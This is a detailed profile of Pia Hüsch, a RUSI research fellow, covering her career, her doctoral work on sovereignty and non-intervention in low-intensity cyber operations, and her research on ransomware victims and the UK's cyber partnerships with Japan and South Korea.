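# Pia Hüsch: career, research and published views on cyber operations, AI and UK technology policy

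## Education and career

Pia Hüsch is an international lawyer by training and a Research Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. She works in its Cyber and Tech research group, where she studies cyber operations between states and how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. She came to RUSI from the University of Glasgow, which awarded her a doctorate in law in 2023. Since then she has co-edited a book on the UK's approach to offensive cyber operations, written on AI policy and given evidence to two House of Commons committees.

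### RUSI and the terms of her work

RUSI dates from 1831. The institute describes itself in the front matter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, as the world's oldest defence and security think tank and the UK's leading one. Its money comes from members, research, publications and conferences. It has no official powers. Its staff try to influence policy by publishing research and bringing together officials, companies and academics.

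The Cyber and Tech group is one of several at RUSI. RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* divides the group's work into four programmes: cyber strategy and statecraft, cyber threats and resilience, disruptive technologies, and cloud computing for national security and defence. James Sullivan directs the group, and its permanent researchers are Research Analysts, Research Fellows or Senior Research Fellows. Hüsch is a member of the in-house staff, not one of the many Associate Fellows who form RUSI's wider network of experts.

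RUSI expects its researchers to explain technical subjects plainly to people without a technical background. A Research Fellow's job combines writing, organising and public speaking, and Hüsch's work on the 2026 book was fairly typical. She edited it with Jamie MacColl and Emma De Angelis, both of RUSI, and Tim Stevens of King's College London. The editors issued an open call for abstracts in September 2025, picked several papers to develop and commissioned others. Hüsch wrote the introduction with her co-editors and a chapter with Charles Coventry on the use of private companies in offensive cyber operations.

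The National Cyber Force, which the UK government set up in 2020 to carry out cyber operations, paid for the book and is also its main subject. One of the force's serving officials wrote a chapter. The book carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone.

An offensive cyber operation is an action through computer networks meant to disrupt, manipulate or damage another party's systems or information. RUSI's *UK Cyber Effects Network* adopts the UK government's wording from the 2022 National Cyber Strategy: "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. A physical effect might be a machine that stops, and a virtual one a server that loses its files. A cognitive effect is a change in what people believe or whom they trust. In their chapter of the 2026 book, Monica Kello and Richard Harknett give the example of the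 National Crime Agency's Operation Cronos against the LockBit ransomware group, which combined technical disruption with an effort to influence the criminals' thinking.

Hüsch sometimes uses the term more narrowly. In their chapter, she and Coventry note that "offensive cyber" has no authoritative definition and choose a narrow one, concentrating on destructive operations and leaving out espionage and supporting work such as training. This suits a chapter about what a government may lawfully ask a company to do, since the hardest legal questions arise where the company would otherwise be breaking the law. It would suit her doctoral work much less well, because there she wrote about operations with no physical effects, such as interference in foreign elections. Many of these would count as offensive under the government's wording but not obviously under the chapter's.

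"Disruptive technologies" is a looser label. RUSI's *Disruptive Technologies*, the page of the programme Hüsch works on, gives examples but no test for what makes a technology disruptive. AI is the principal focus, and a series of technical briefings covers AI, quantum technologies, space and telecommunications. RUSI gives two reasons for studying these technologies as a matter of security policy. The first is that the sensors, computing power and data they rely on often come through global supply chains, so a state that wants the technology has to consider who supplies it. The second is that the people who build the technologies and the people who write policy for them struggle to understand one another. The programme's topics range from military uses, such as finding targets and automating logistics, to how new technology affects terrorism, climate and the balance of power between regions.

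### Education

Hüsch took a bachelor's degree (LLB) in European Law at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, then a master's degree (LLM) with distinction in international law and security at Glasgow. Her RUSI staff profile, *Dr Pia Hüsch*, lists both degrees but gives no dates, nor do other biographies.

Her doctorate is much better documented because Glasgow keeps a public record of the thesis. *State sovereignty in the 21st century* (Hüsch, 2023) examines how the international rules on sovereignty and non-intervention apply to cyber operations without physical effects. The university received the thesis on 21 June 2023 and dates the award to the same year. A CoSS Scholarship, from Glasgow's College of Social Sciences, supported the research. The record lists Professor Robin Geiss, Dr Charlie Peevers, Dr Henry Lovat and Dr Asli Ozcelik Olcay as supervisors. The university embargoed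 the full text until 2 October 2026, so most readers had only the abstract until then.

Geiss is the most prominent of the four in the field of arms and security. According to the University of Glasgow's *Professor Robin Geiss*, he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross before he joined the law school in 2013, and he directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security until April 2021. He then left to head the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research but remained an affiliate professor at Glasgow. He left in the middle of Hüsch's doctoral work, which may be one reason she had four supervisors.

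### Posts before RUSI

RUSI lists three earlier posts in her profile: visiting researcher at McGill University in Canada, a job at the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security, and one in the Brussels office of the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a think tank on relations between America and Europe. It gives no dates or duties for them. No public biography of Hüsch describes her work at McGill or the German Marshall Fund, or shows whether she was there before or during her doctorate.

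The Glasgow centre where Hüsch worked is a research group within the law school, with around 30 active research staff and doctoral students according to the University of Glasgow's *GCILS*. In June 2021, the European Society of International Law introduced the Glasgow team organising its 2022 research forum, planned for late March. The society's *Organisers Committee* (2021) describes Hüsch as a doctoral researcher who taught public international law as a Graduate Teaching Assistant and also worked at the centre, so the job overlapped with her PhD at least in that year. Her duties at the centre are not stated, but for the forum she was to help with social media and the events for early-career researchers.

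Hüsch was still at Glasgow in May 2022, when she wrote a post for the international law blog *Opinio Juris* about reports that part of the internet traffic of Kherson, a Ukrainian region under Russian occupation, had been rerouted. She asked whether this broke the rule of non-intervention. The biographical note to the post, *Rerouting Parts of Ukrainian Internet Traffic* (Hüsch, 2022), lists her as a Graduate Teaching Assistant and PhD candidate.

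### Posts at RUSI

RUSI has not published the date Hüsch joined, but she was a Research Analyst there in cyber, technology and national security by 13 April 2023, when she was on a panel at King's College London with researchers from Chatham House and RAND Europe. The web notice for the panel, the Project for the Study of the 21st Century's *King's College London* (2025), gives the date as "Thursday 13th April" without a year. The year must be 2023, because 13 April fell on a Thursday that year and the notice lists a 2022 fellowship for another speaker. Hüsch therefore joined RUSI within eleven months of the Kherson post and at least two months before Glasgow received her finished thesis.

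Hüsch was still a Research Analyst on 24 October 2023, when she appeared before MPs looking into AI and diplomacy, according to the witness list in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She had been promoted to Research Fellow by 15 May 2024, when she led a seminar at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the institute's *Offensive cyber operations under international law* (2024).

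Her title has not changed since. She gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as a Research Fellow on 15 July 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025), and MacColl and colleagues used the same title for her in July 2026. RUSI lists her as a Research Fellow in Cyber and Tech on the project team of the UK Cyber Effects Network, the group of researchers and practitioners behind the 2026 book. The list is undated, but it appears beside an announcement that the book is out and that the call for papers for a second volume has closed, so it is later than the book. The list is the best public evidence for her position in late 2026.

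Her responsibilities seem to have grown without a change of grade. Her author page on 38 North, a website of North Korea analysis, describes her as leading RUSI's research on disruptive technologies, while the biography in the 2026 book describes her only as conducting it. RUSI's staff list for the programme supports the first description, since the only Cyber and Tech staff on it are Hüsch and Sullivan. The others come from the institute's military sciences and finance teams. Sullivan directs the whole Cyber and Tech group, so any leadership role Hüsch has is limited to this research.

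### What "international lawyer" means here

Hüsch introduced herself to the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 as "an international lawyer by training", citing her PhD in international law and cyber operations. Academics often use "international lawyer" for anyone who researches or teaches international law, whether or not they have advised clients. Her biographies list degrees, teaching, research posts and think-tank work, but no admission to a bar, law firm or government legal post, and nothing else in the public record shows that she has practised.

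In the 2026 chapter, Hüsch and Coventry write about the legal side of offensive cyber operations as outsiders trying to open the subject up. They complain that it has been left to the government's "tight-lipped legal advisers" and to corporate legal departments, and that academics and the public see little of it. They drew on published literature, a workshop of the UK Cyber Effects Network and anonymous conversations with some of its members. They had no access to classified information, and they say the chapter is not a comprehensive legal analysis.

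Hüsch used her training with a general audience at the Oxford seminar in May 2024. She led participants through a simulated large-scale cyber attack in which they acted as international legal advisers. They had to work out what would make the operation unlawful, how the state under attack could lawfully respond and when self-defence would apply. The Oxford Internet Institute told them they needed no previous knowledge of international law.

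### Differences between her profiles

Hüsch has a PhD, according to the University of Glasgow's record. Her RUSI biography calls her "Dr" and mentions her doctoral research, but lists only her LLM and LLB. The Oxford biography of 2024 is otherwise almost identical and includes the PhD. RUSI's text probably predates the degree, because its sentence about her doctoral research also appears in the notice for a King's College panel in April 2023, before she had submitted her final thesis to Glasgow's repository. Someone probably updated her job title later and left the rest unchanged.

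The RUSI profile and the biography in the 2026 book also differ in the subjects they list. The RUSI profile lists her current research as the regulation of cyber security, ransomware and its victims, offensive cyber operations and disruptive technologies, and her further interests as election interference, cyberwarfare and the governance of cyberspace. The book biography first lists disruptive technologies and how security concerns shape countries' policies on science, technology and innovation, followed by technology policy (including AI policy), offensive cyber operations and cyber policy in the Indo-Pacific. It does not mention ransomware, election interference, McGill, the German Marshall Fund or either of her earlier degrees. 38 North has nearly the same text.

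Her publications partly support this change. In August 2025 the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign policy institute in Rome, published her paper *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?*, which it lists under her name. But her later biographies still mention offensive cyber operations, and her 2026 chapter is about law. She has added technology policy to her cyber work and given it more prominence, which is a smaller change than the biographies might suggest.

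## Doctoral research on cyber operations and international law

In her doctoral thesis, Hüsch calls cyber operations without physical effects "low-intensity". Governments broadly agree that international law covers such operations, but they do not agree on how it applies. She concentrates on sovereignty, which is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and affairs, and non-intervention, which is the rule against coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself.

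Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) describes the vast majority of hostile cyber activity between states as persistent, low-level intrusion that falls short of a use of force. The better-known law on war and self-defence therefore does not cover it, and a state that wants to call it unlawful has to rely on other rules.

The account below is based on the abstract of her thesis and the published summary of a related journal article, which include her questions and conclusions but little of the reasoning that connects them.

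### Method

Hüsch used doctrinal analysis, the standard method of academic lawyers, which involves collecting the treaties, judgments and government statements on a question and working out what the law requires. She placed this analysis within a history of how technology has changed international law, and compared sovereignty in cyberspace with sovereignty at sea, in airspace and in outer space.

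The comparison is useful because states settled on different rules for the sea, the air and outer space. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, summarised the rules for the sea and the air in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. A state is sovereign over its territorial sea, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it. There is no such right in the air, where the 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state complete and exclusive sovereignty above its territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any state from claiming outer space.

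Cyberspace resembles all of these a little. Data constantly crosses borders, as ships do, but every server is in some state's territory. Hüsch does not say in the abstract which comparison she thinks is closest.

### Governance, rules and jurisdiction

Hüsch organised her analysis of sovereignty around three issues: governance, the principle versus rule debate, and jurisdiction.

Governance is broadly about who should control the internet. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russia and China, which want strict national control, with the United States and EU members, which support an open, global network. The dispute continues. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China now wants respect for "digital sovereignty" as well as the "cyber sovereignty" it already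 promoted. At the UN, a Chinese diplomat may use "sovereignty" to mean control over networks at home, while a French diplomat may use it to mean protection from foreign hackers.

The principle versus rule debate is narrower and more technical. It concerns whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can itself break, or a background principle from which other rules, such as non-intervention, follow. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful, to make the offender stop. If sovereignty is only a principle, the victim must show that the operation broke some other rule before taking them.

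The British government is the main defender of the second view. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, argued in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty existed for cyber activity. Braverman kept to that position as Attorney General in her May 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*. The Pentagon's general counsel was more tentative in 2020, finding too little consistent state practice to conclude that the law generally prohibits such operations.

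Most other governments that have taken a side treat sovereignty as a rule. They include Austria, Canada, Finland, France, Germany and Iran, according to *Scenario 01*, a worked legal example from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. But they disagree about how much it takes to break the rule. The French government says any unauthorised penetration of French systems may be enough, while Canada and Germany exclude operations with negligible effects. Many governments follow, to varying degrees, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international experts, which considers factors such as whether systems stopped working and whether the operation interfered with a function that belongs to government.

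There is more agreement about the most and least harmful operations. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports on a survey of allied positions by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. Most allies would probably consider an operation a breach of sovereignty if it causes physical damage, injury or death, but not if its effects are negligible. They would judge everything in between case by case. Low-intensity operations, as Hüsch defines them, have no physical effects, so any with more than negligible effects are likely to fall in this disputed middle range.

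Jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce law over people, property and conduct. It mostly follows territory, and according to the CCDCOE analysis it covers private as well as public computer systems on a state's soil. This is hard to apply to cloud storage. If a British political party keeps its email on an Irish server run by an American company, it is not obvious whose sovereignty a hacker violates by copying it. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that the African Union's 2024 common position ties the breach to the location of the servers. On its face, that would make Ireland the injured state and leave Britain, whose politics were the target, without a claim based on sovereignty.

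### What makes an intervention unlawful

Non-intervention has a firmer legal basis. The International Court of Justice found the rule in customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, although the UN Charter does not spell out a rule of non-intervention between states. The finding came in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over its support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports.

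The judges set two requirements. The intervention must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*. It must also use coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. A foreign president who criticises a candidate comments on a reserved matter but does not coerce anyone. A government that threatens sanctions to make another state keep a treaty applies pressure, but the other state is no longer free to decide that matter because it agreed to the treaty.

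The Court did not define coercion exactly, because it chose to define only the aspects of the rule that it needed for the dispute before it. That dispute concerned armed force, where the judges thought coercion was particularly obvious, so they did not need to decide when pressure without force becomes coercive.

### An example: hacked emails before an election

Hüsch's thesis includes a case study on foreign election interference. The following example is adapted from an incident in the CCDCOE scenario, not taken from her thesis. State B's intelligence service breaks into the email of a political party in State A and posts the messages online shortly before a national election. The emails are genuine, nobody touches the voting system, and B is undoubtedly responsible. The scenario's real examples include the leaks of Democratic National Committee emails in 2016 and of French campaign material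 in 2017.

If sovereignty is a rule, B's theft of the emails might violate A's sovereignty. The CCDCOE analysis, which treats the theft and the leak separately, finds that posting the emails does not in itself do so. A has a good case if B sent agents into A to copy the messages from a server. A remote break-in is harder to establish as a violation. It could be enough under the French approach, and also under the African Union's if the servers are in A. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would require some harmful effect, and copying a mailbox does not impair it. A could argue that B interfered with a government function, but a party's campaign is less clearly one than the running of the election. The rule may therefore cover the theft but not the leak, which was the part of the operation meant to influence votes.

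If sovereignty is only a principle, neither the theft nor the leak is unlawful as a violation of sovereignty. A's own criminal law probably still prohibits the hacking, and the people whose emails B stole may have a claim under the human right to privacy. A can also impose sanctions or take other unfriendly but lawful steps whether or not B broke international law, as Braverman pointed out. But A may take countermeasures only if it can show that B broke another rule, most obviously the rule of non-intervention.

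The first requirement is easy to meet there. The Court's list includes the choice of a political system, and Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, sees no real difficulty in bringing influence on voters within it. Coercion is harder to establish. Changing the vote count would probably qualify, because it takes away the electorate's choice. CCDCOE concludes that the leak probably would not. Voters who read the emails still choose for themselves and may even be better informed.

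Braverman offered a wider definition of coercion that helps A somewhat. Under it, an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over a matter it may decide freely, even if no one can identify a specific act the state was forced into. But her election examples are attacks on vote counting and voter registration. She also accepted that states routinely and legitimately gather information and try to influence one another, and a theft followed by a leak looks uncomfortably like a combination of the two.

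It may not matter whether the leak changed the result. The African Union regards even an unsuccessful intervention as unlawful, according to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a collection of national and regional positions. A would still have to show that B was trying to coerce it.

### Hüsch's conclusions

Hüsch traces these difficulties to disagreements older than the debate on cyber operations. States already understood both principles differently, and cyber operations sometimes made the problem worse. The Nicaragua judgment of 1986 supports her on coercion, which the Court left largely undefined. Her explanation seems less complete for sovereignty. Rules about territory are harder to apply to an intruder who never enters the country than to a soldier or spy who does, and there is particularly little agreement on thresholds for remote operations.

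She also concludes that states prefer to keep non-intervention ambiguous, but they can be silent for other reasons. Few governments dispute that non-intervention is a binding rule, so their lawyers have less to argue about than they do with sovereignty. Some governments also need help to produce a position at all, and the EU runs training for this. Still, states do have a reason to prefer ambiguity, because a government that defines coercion broadly restricts its own intelligence services as well as its opponents'. Braverman wanted clearer law, but in the same speech she promoted the UK's National Cyber Force and spoke of "using our full freedom of manoeuvre within the law".

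Hüsch therefore thinks meaningful agreement on exactly how sovereignty applies is unrealistic, and more detailed regulation of low-intensity operations is unlikely while states benefit from legal grey zones. So far she has been right about regulation. A UN working group open to all member states discussed the subject from 2021 to 2025 without producing a treaty. Russia, China, Iran and others proposed new binding rules, while the EU, Japan, Australia and others held that existing law was sufficient. *International law*, a study by Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes this disagreement, one of the main obstacles to a treaty. States' interest in keeping grey zones may partly explain the lack of a treaty, but the two sides also disagree about whether a treaty is the right tool.

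The evidence on sovereignty is more mixed. Pijpers, in *Careful What You Wish For* (2023), found that the recent surge in governments' legal opinions had increased the differences between governments. Kasper and Veersalu see more agreement, but only among NATO members, and the British position on sovereignty remains an exception even within that group.

### The Nordic Journal article

Hüsch developed her point about the neglect of non-intervention in *Non-Intervention Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2023), published in the *Nordic Journal of International Law* that October. She had presented it at a conference in Copenhagen on 29 September 2022, according to the programme, *Nordic perspectives on the international legal regulation of cyberspace* (University of Copenhagen, 2022). The article compared what scholars and governments had written about sovereignty and non-intervention. It found that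 both groups had examined sovereignty closely. Scholars had also debated how to reinterpret the thresholds for unlawful intervention, but governments had not taken up that debate in their statements.

She argued that Nordic countries had a particular interest in advancing the discussion and could bring non-intervention out of the "shadow" of the sovereignty debate. The article's summary does not give her reasons. Schack and Kjeldgaard-Pedersen, who edited the special issue in which the article appeared, later wrote more generally in *International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) that hostile actors exploit unclear law and that smaller liberal nations have plenty of reasons to help shape it. Hüsch may have had something similar in mind. A small, open democracy is more likely to suffer election interference than to carry it out, so it gives up little by supporting a broad definition of coercion.

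The Danish government's position shows how much work remained. It accepts non-intervention as a rule of customary law, but its example of a cyber intervention, altering electronic ballots to affect an election result, is one that hardly anyone would dispute.

### Do states neglect non-intervention?

The British government is an awkward case for Hüsch because Braverman centred her speech, four months before the Copenhagen conference, on non-intervention and applied it to energy, medical care, the economy and elections. Braverman's examples of conduct that could be unlawful included shutting down hospital computers, disrupting vaccine supplies and disabling the networks a state uses to collect tax.

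One speech does not refute a claim about what states *primarily* discussed. Britain also had a special reason to give the speech, since a government that denies that a sovereignty rule exists has to rely more on non-intervention. And Braverman did not set a precise threshold, saying that the boundaries of coercion had yet to crystallise and that each case would depend on its facts.

Many more governments have since published positions, individually or collectively, bringing the total to more than 100 states, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The statement names non-intervention alongside sovereignty. The count depends heavily on two joint documents from 2024, the African Union's position and an EU declaration. Besides condemning failed attempts at intervention, the African Union presumes that offers of mediation and diplomatic talks are not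 coercive, and it expects states to prevent others from using their territory for unlawful interventions. Austria's position also covers both non-intervention and sovereignty, as Vindobona's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* reports.

Other evidence favours Hüsch. New Zealand updated its position in June 2025, and MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) lists the main changes as collective countermeasures, due diligence and the law of armed conflict, but not non-intervention. Gronke and Steinbrecher also include sovereignty but not non-intervention among the priorities they report from the early sessions of the UN working group. Their list is not exhaustive, however, and a UN expert group had already affirmed non-intervention in 2015.

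Hüsch's narrower complaint about thresholds has held up better than the claim that states neglect non-intervention as such, which is hard to defend in 2026. NATO allies agree that election interference by a state can be a prohibited intervention, but ComplexDiscovery reports that the example they repeatedly cite is tampering with the electoral process. Their agreement does not settle whether stealing and publishing a party's emails is unlawful.

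## Research on cyber partnerships and ransomware

At RUSI, Hüsch moved from studying legal texts to interview-based research. She and her colleagues have studied ransomware victims and Britain's cyber partnerships with Japan and South Korea. UK government bodies funded all or part of each project, and each project also assesses something the government does.

### Ransomware and its victims

Ransomware criminals break into an organisation's computers and demand money to restore encrypted files, keep stolen ones private, or both. In *The Scourge of Ransomware*, MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues (2024) examined the harm this does in the UK beyond the immediate cost. Hüsch is the second of seven authors. She had co-written a RUSI commentary on ransomware in November 2022, so she was probably at the institute several months before the King's College panel of April 2023.

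RUSI and the University of Kent carried out the research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, funded it together with the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security. Between November 2022 and March 2023, the team interviewed 20 people from organisations that criminals had attacked and 22 specialists, such as incident responders, lawyers, insurers and police. The team also held two workshops, with 26 and 21 participants.

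The authors classify harms by how directly they result from the attack. First-order harms affect the organisation attacked and its staff, and second-order harms affect the people and organisations that depend on it. Third-order harms are the cumulative effects on society, the economy and national security. Within each order, they use a 2018 taxonomy that divides harm into physical or digital, financial, reputational, psychological and social types.

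The attack on Hackney Council in London in October 2020 caused all three orders of harm. Staff lost access to their systems. A disabled resident told a journalist that she could not get social care for several months and could not wash herself. By the time of the study, the council had spent £12.2 million on recovery, after nearly a decade of budget cuts. The authors count this diversion of public money as a harm to society.

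Interviewees repeatedly said that people overlook the psychological harm. Stress and lost sleep were common. IT staff were often affected most, because they understood how serious the attack was and felt responsible for the systems. One engineering company brought in a post-traumatic stress support team. More serious illness was rare, but another victim said the attack had brought them close to suicide, and a third had a heart attack and said the stress of managing the incident was a key factor.

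Outside help often cost far more than the ransom demanded. Lost business could also be expensive. One charity had to delay membership renewals worth £3 million by a month. None of the victims interviewed said their organisation had closed, but the study recruited staff from surviving organisations, so it was unlikely to find many closures.

The interviews also weaken the case for paying criminals to delete stolen data. Victims often overestimated the damage to their reputation, and clients could be sympathetic, especially if the organisation kept providing its service. The team found no evidence that ransomware groups systematically use stolen personal data for fraud, which is less profitable than extortion.

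The evidence on fraud is somewhat uncertain because the team did not interview the customers, patients or pupils whose data criminals had taken, and someone defrauded two years later may not know which leak was responsible. Leaks can also be dangerous without leading to fraud. For example, interviewees said a leak could expose domestic abuse survivors who had moved to escape their abusers.

Hüsch was the lead author of the project's next RUSI paper, *'Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted'*, published in July 2024. She, Mott and colleagues used the same 42 interviews to study what makes an attack better or worse for its victims. Preparation, good outside help and a united workplace made attacks easier on victims, while a culture of blame and bad timing, such as the start of a school year, made them worse.

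They recommend putting psychological harm at the centre of support for victims, for example through counselling, compensation or time off in lieu. They also want police and intelligence agencies to tell victims when their information has been useful. Victims expected little technical expertise from the police but felt especially unsupported when nobody returned their calls. The NCSC, one of the project's funders, had a better reputation, but many people did not know when it would help, so the authors want the government to say who qualifies.

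Both papers are limited by their samples: the interviewees were volunteers, mostly British, and few came from small firms. Hüsch and colleagues add that people willing to talk may have been more likely to have contacted the police and less likely to have paid a negotiated ransom.

*There was a bit of PTSD every time I walked through the office door*, by Mott, Turner and colleagues (2024), is a related article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. It lists Hüsch as a co-author under the spelling "Huesch". It reports 83 participants because it includes people who attended only the workshops. The authors argue that ransomware is a crisis for the whole organisation, and that managers can reduce the harm through preparation, leadership and communication. The article comes from the same project as the RUSI papers, so it does not independently confirm them.

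### The UK–Japan partnership

Britain and Japan agreed a cyber partnership in May 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Accord, a broader agreement on security, trade and global problems. The partnership's priorities were cooperation with private companies, stronger cyber capabilities and shared international interests. In *What Next for the UK–Japan Cyber Partnership?* (2024), Jarnecki, Philip Shetler-Jones and Hüsch examined its first year and asked what the two governments should do next.

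The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) funded the study through its Indo-Pacific Cyber Programme. The researchers conducted 29 interviews in London, in Tokyo and online between November 2023 and February 2024, and held a roundtable with more than 15 participants, mainly from Japanese companies. They made limited use of Japanese-language sources. One researcher spoke Japanese, and the team read some of the literature using translation software.

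Interviewees regularly mentioned the fighter jet that Britain, Japan and Italy are developing under the Global Combat Air Programme and want operational by 2035. The project requires each country to trust the others with sensitive information, and work on cyber security builds that trust. The jet also gives politicians a reason to keep supporting this work, but serious public trouble with the jet could damage the rest of the relationship.

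The British and Japanese governments also hold similar positions on Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific. Japanese interviewees liked Britain's openness about cyber policy and found it closer to Japan in size than the United States is. Several people praised the embassy officials who maintain the contacts.

Language differences slow the partnership, and the same English phrase sometimes means different things in the two countries. In Britain, "active cyber defence" is an NCSC programme against common, high-volume attacks. The Japanese version includes powers to "penetrate and neutralize" an attacker's servers in advance, which has raised questions in Japan about privacy and self-defence. Information security in Japan's defence sector has also long been in doubt. Some officials have missed the annual talks for lack of funding.

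Jarnecki and his co-authors recommend a fourth area of work, "cyber-resilient ecosystems", which would cover cooperation on government structures, legislation, regulation and standards. It would include talks on technical standards and mutual recognition of professional qualifications. In the existing areas, they want more staff exchanges, secure ways to share intelligence and joint training for countries in South-East Asia. They also want a progress report every two or three years.

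They advise against formalising cooperation between Britain and Japan on cybercrime investigations, because few cases overlap and the two countries already cooperate when a case requires it. They also recommend that the FCDO consider expanding its training in South-East Asia, but this advice is less independent because the programme that paid for the study does similar work.

The two governments have since made a new agreement, which the UK Government announced in *UK–Japan strategic cyber partnership* (2026) on 31 January 2026, during Keir Starmer's visit to Japan. Its three pillars are defence against cyber threats, resilience across society, and growth and innovation. The resilience pillar resembles the area that the RUSI researchers wanted to add, although the officials they interviewed already regarded that work as a priority.

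### The UK–South Korea partnership

Britain and South Korea launched a Strategic Cyber Partnership on 22 November 2023. The UK Government's *UK-Republic of Korea Strategic Cyber Partnership* (2023) lists its pillars as resilience, shared international interests, and the detection and deterrence of threats. Hüsch and Jarnecki assessed the partnership's progress in *Strengthening UK–South Korea Cyber Security Cooperation* (March 2026), ahead of talks planned for that year. The UK government sponsored the project, according to RUSI's *Republic of Korea–UK Strategic Cyber Partnership*. The project included interviews with people in government, industry and academia, which RUSI's press release describes only as "extensive".

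South Korea and Britain prioritise different cyber threats. South Korea named North Korea as the main threat in its 2024 cyber strategy, and its intelligence service linked 80% of attacks on public-sector networks in 2023 to the North. Britain gives priority to China and Russia. It also regularly names North Korea, but often alongside other states.

The authors still see reasons to cooperate. South Korea knows a great deal about North Korean hackers, and this knowledge can help Britain protect its supply chains. In its press release, RUSI supports the supply-chain argument by noting that cars, iron and steel, power generators and miscellaneous electronic goods make up 51.1% of British imports from South Korea. The argument is more persuasive for connected cars and electronics than for steel, which cannot carry malicious software into a British network.

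Britain and South Korea have no General Security Agreement, which would set out how each must protect the other's classified information. Officials told the authors that this was an obstacle to sharing intelligence. The paper recommends exploring an agreement. It also recommends including companies in the exchange of threat intelligence, which may be quicker where the companies' findings are not classified.

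Hüsch and Jarnecki found that cooperation between the two countries was episodic, and they recommend more frequent joint activities. They also recommend matched funding for joint research, more commercial contact and mutual recognition of basic security requirements for consumer technology. They think the two countries should discuss doctrine for offensive operations as well.

British hopes have met the most resistance over attribution, the naming of the state or group behind an attack. British officials value joint public attribution as a deterrent, and it was one of the UK's main reasons for entering the partnership, but South Korea has been more reluctant. Japan has also been cautious, though in March 2024 it supported Britain's attribution of activity to the Chinese state-sponsored group APT31. Jarnecki and his co-authors thought the remaining difficulty with Japan was more political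 than technical. For South Korea, the 2026 paper recommends looking beyond public political attribution. One alternative may be a joint technical advisory like the one Britain and South Korea issued in 2023 about North Korean attacks on software supply chains.

### North Korea and Russia

In March 2026, Hüsch and Jarnecki published a companion article with 38 North, *DPRK and Russian Collaboration in Cyberspace as a Driver for UK-ROK Cyber Cooperation*, on the problem that the UK and South Korea face different enemies. They argue that if Russian and North Korean hackers are starting to work together, the two countries share a threat.

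They start with the partnership treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024. North Korea has since sent troops and shells to help Russia in Ukraine, and Russia has supplied food, fuel and help with military technology. Because the treaty also covers information security, many observers think cyber cooperation is increasingly likely, but there is much less public evidence of it than of military cooperation.

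Some of that evidence comes from ransomware. Many ransomware groups rent their tools to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks for a share of the profits. Microsoft observed Moonstone Sleet, a group linked to the North Korean state, becoming an affiliate of Qilin, a Russian ransomware group. The security company Bitdefender linked this to a surge in attacks on South Korea in late 2025. Symantec has reported that Lazarus, another North Korean group, worked with Medusa, a ransomware operation that probably runs from Russia.

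Gamaredon, a group Ukraine links to Russia's FSB security service, may also have shared a server with Lazarus. On 24 July 2025 the security company Gen Digital identified an internet address that Gamaredon was using to control its malware. Four days later the same server was hosting a disguised version of Lazarus malware.

Hüsch and Jarnecki describe cyber cooperation between Russia and North Korea as "more a prospect than a reality". No other threat intelligence company had publicly confirmed the server finding, and the two researchers accept that neither it nor the ransomware links are conclusive evidence of operational cooperation. The ransomware links may be little more than North Koreans using a criminal service that Russia tolerates. Two groups could also use the same server within days of each other without knowing it, for example by renting it from the same supplier.

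They propose joint work in three areas, including attribution and intelligence sharing. They suggest that evidence of joint Russian and North Korean activity could make both partner governments more willing to name those responsible. They also want greater efforts to remove obstacles to sharing intelligence, including the lack of a General Security Agreement.

The third area is a common understanding of responsible offensive operations. Britain says its operations comply with domestic and international law. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the National Cyber Force adds that they should be accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that they should have proper oversight, hit the intended target and have effects that planners have assessed beforehand. South Korea is moving towards a more offensive posture, so the authors think the two countries should compare doctrine.

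### If the cooperation proves weak

Most of these recommendations would still hold if Russia were not helping North Korea. North Korea attacks software supply chains and steals cryptocurrency with or without Russian help, so South Korean intelligence would still be useful to Britain, and a General Security Agreement would make it easier to share. Discussions of offensive doctrine depend on what Britain and South Korea themselves plan to do, and the proposals on research, trade and consumer technology hardly depend on Russia. The UK–Japan study also found that partners can benefit from watching different adversaries, because each partner has information the other lacks.

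Without joint operations, the argument about attribution would be weakened most, because it relies on them to overcome South Korea's reluctance. Seoul would have little new reason to join Britain in accusing Russia. Even good evidence might not be enough, since a government can be confident about who carried out an attack and still prefer to say nothing in public.

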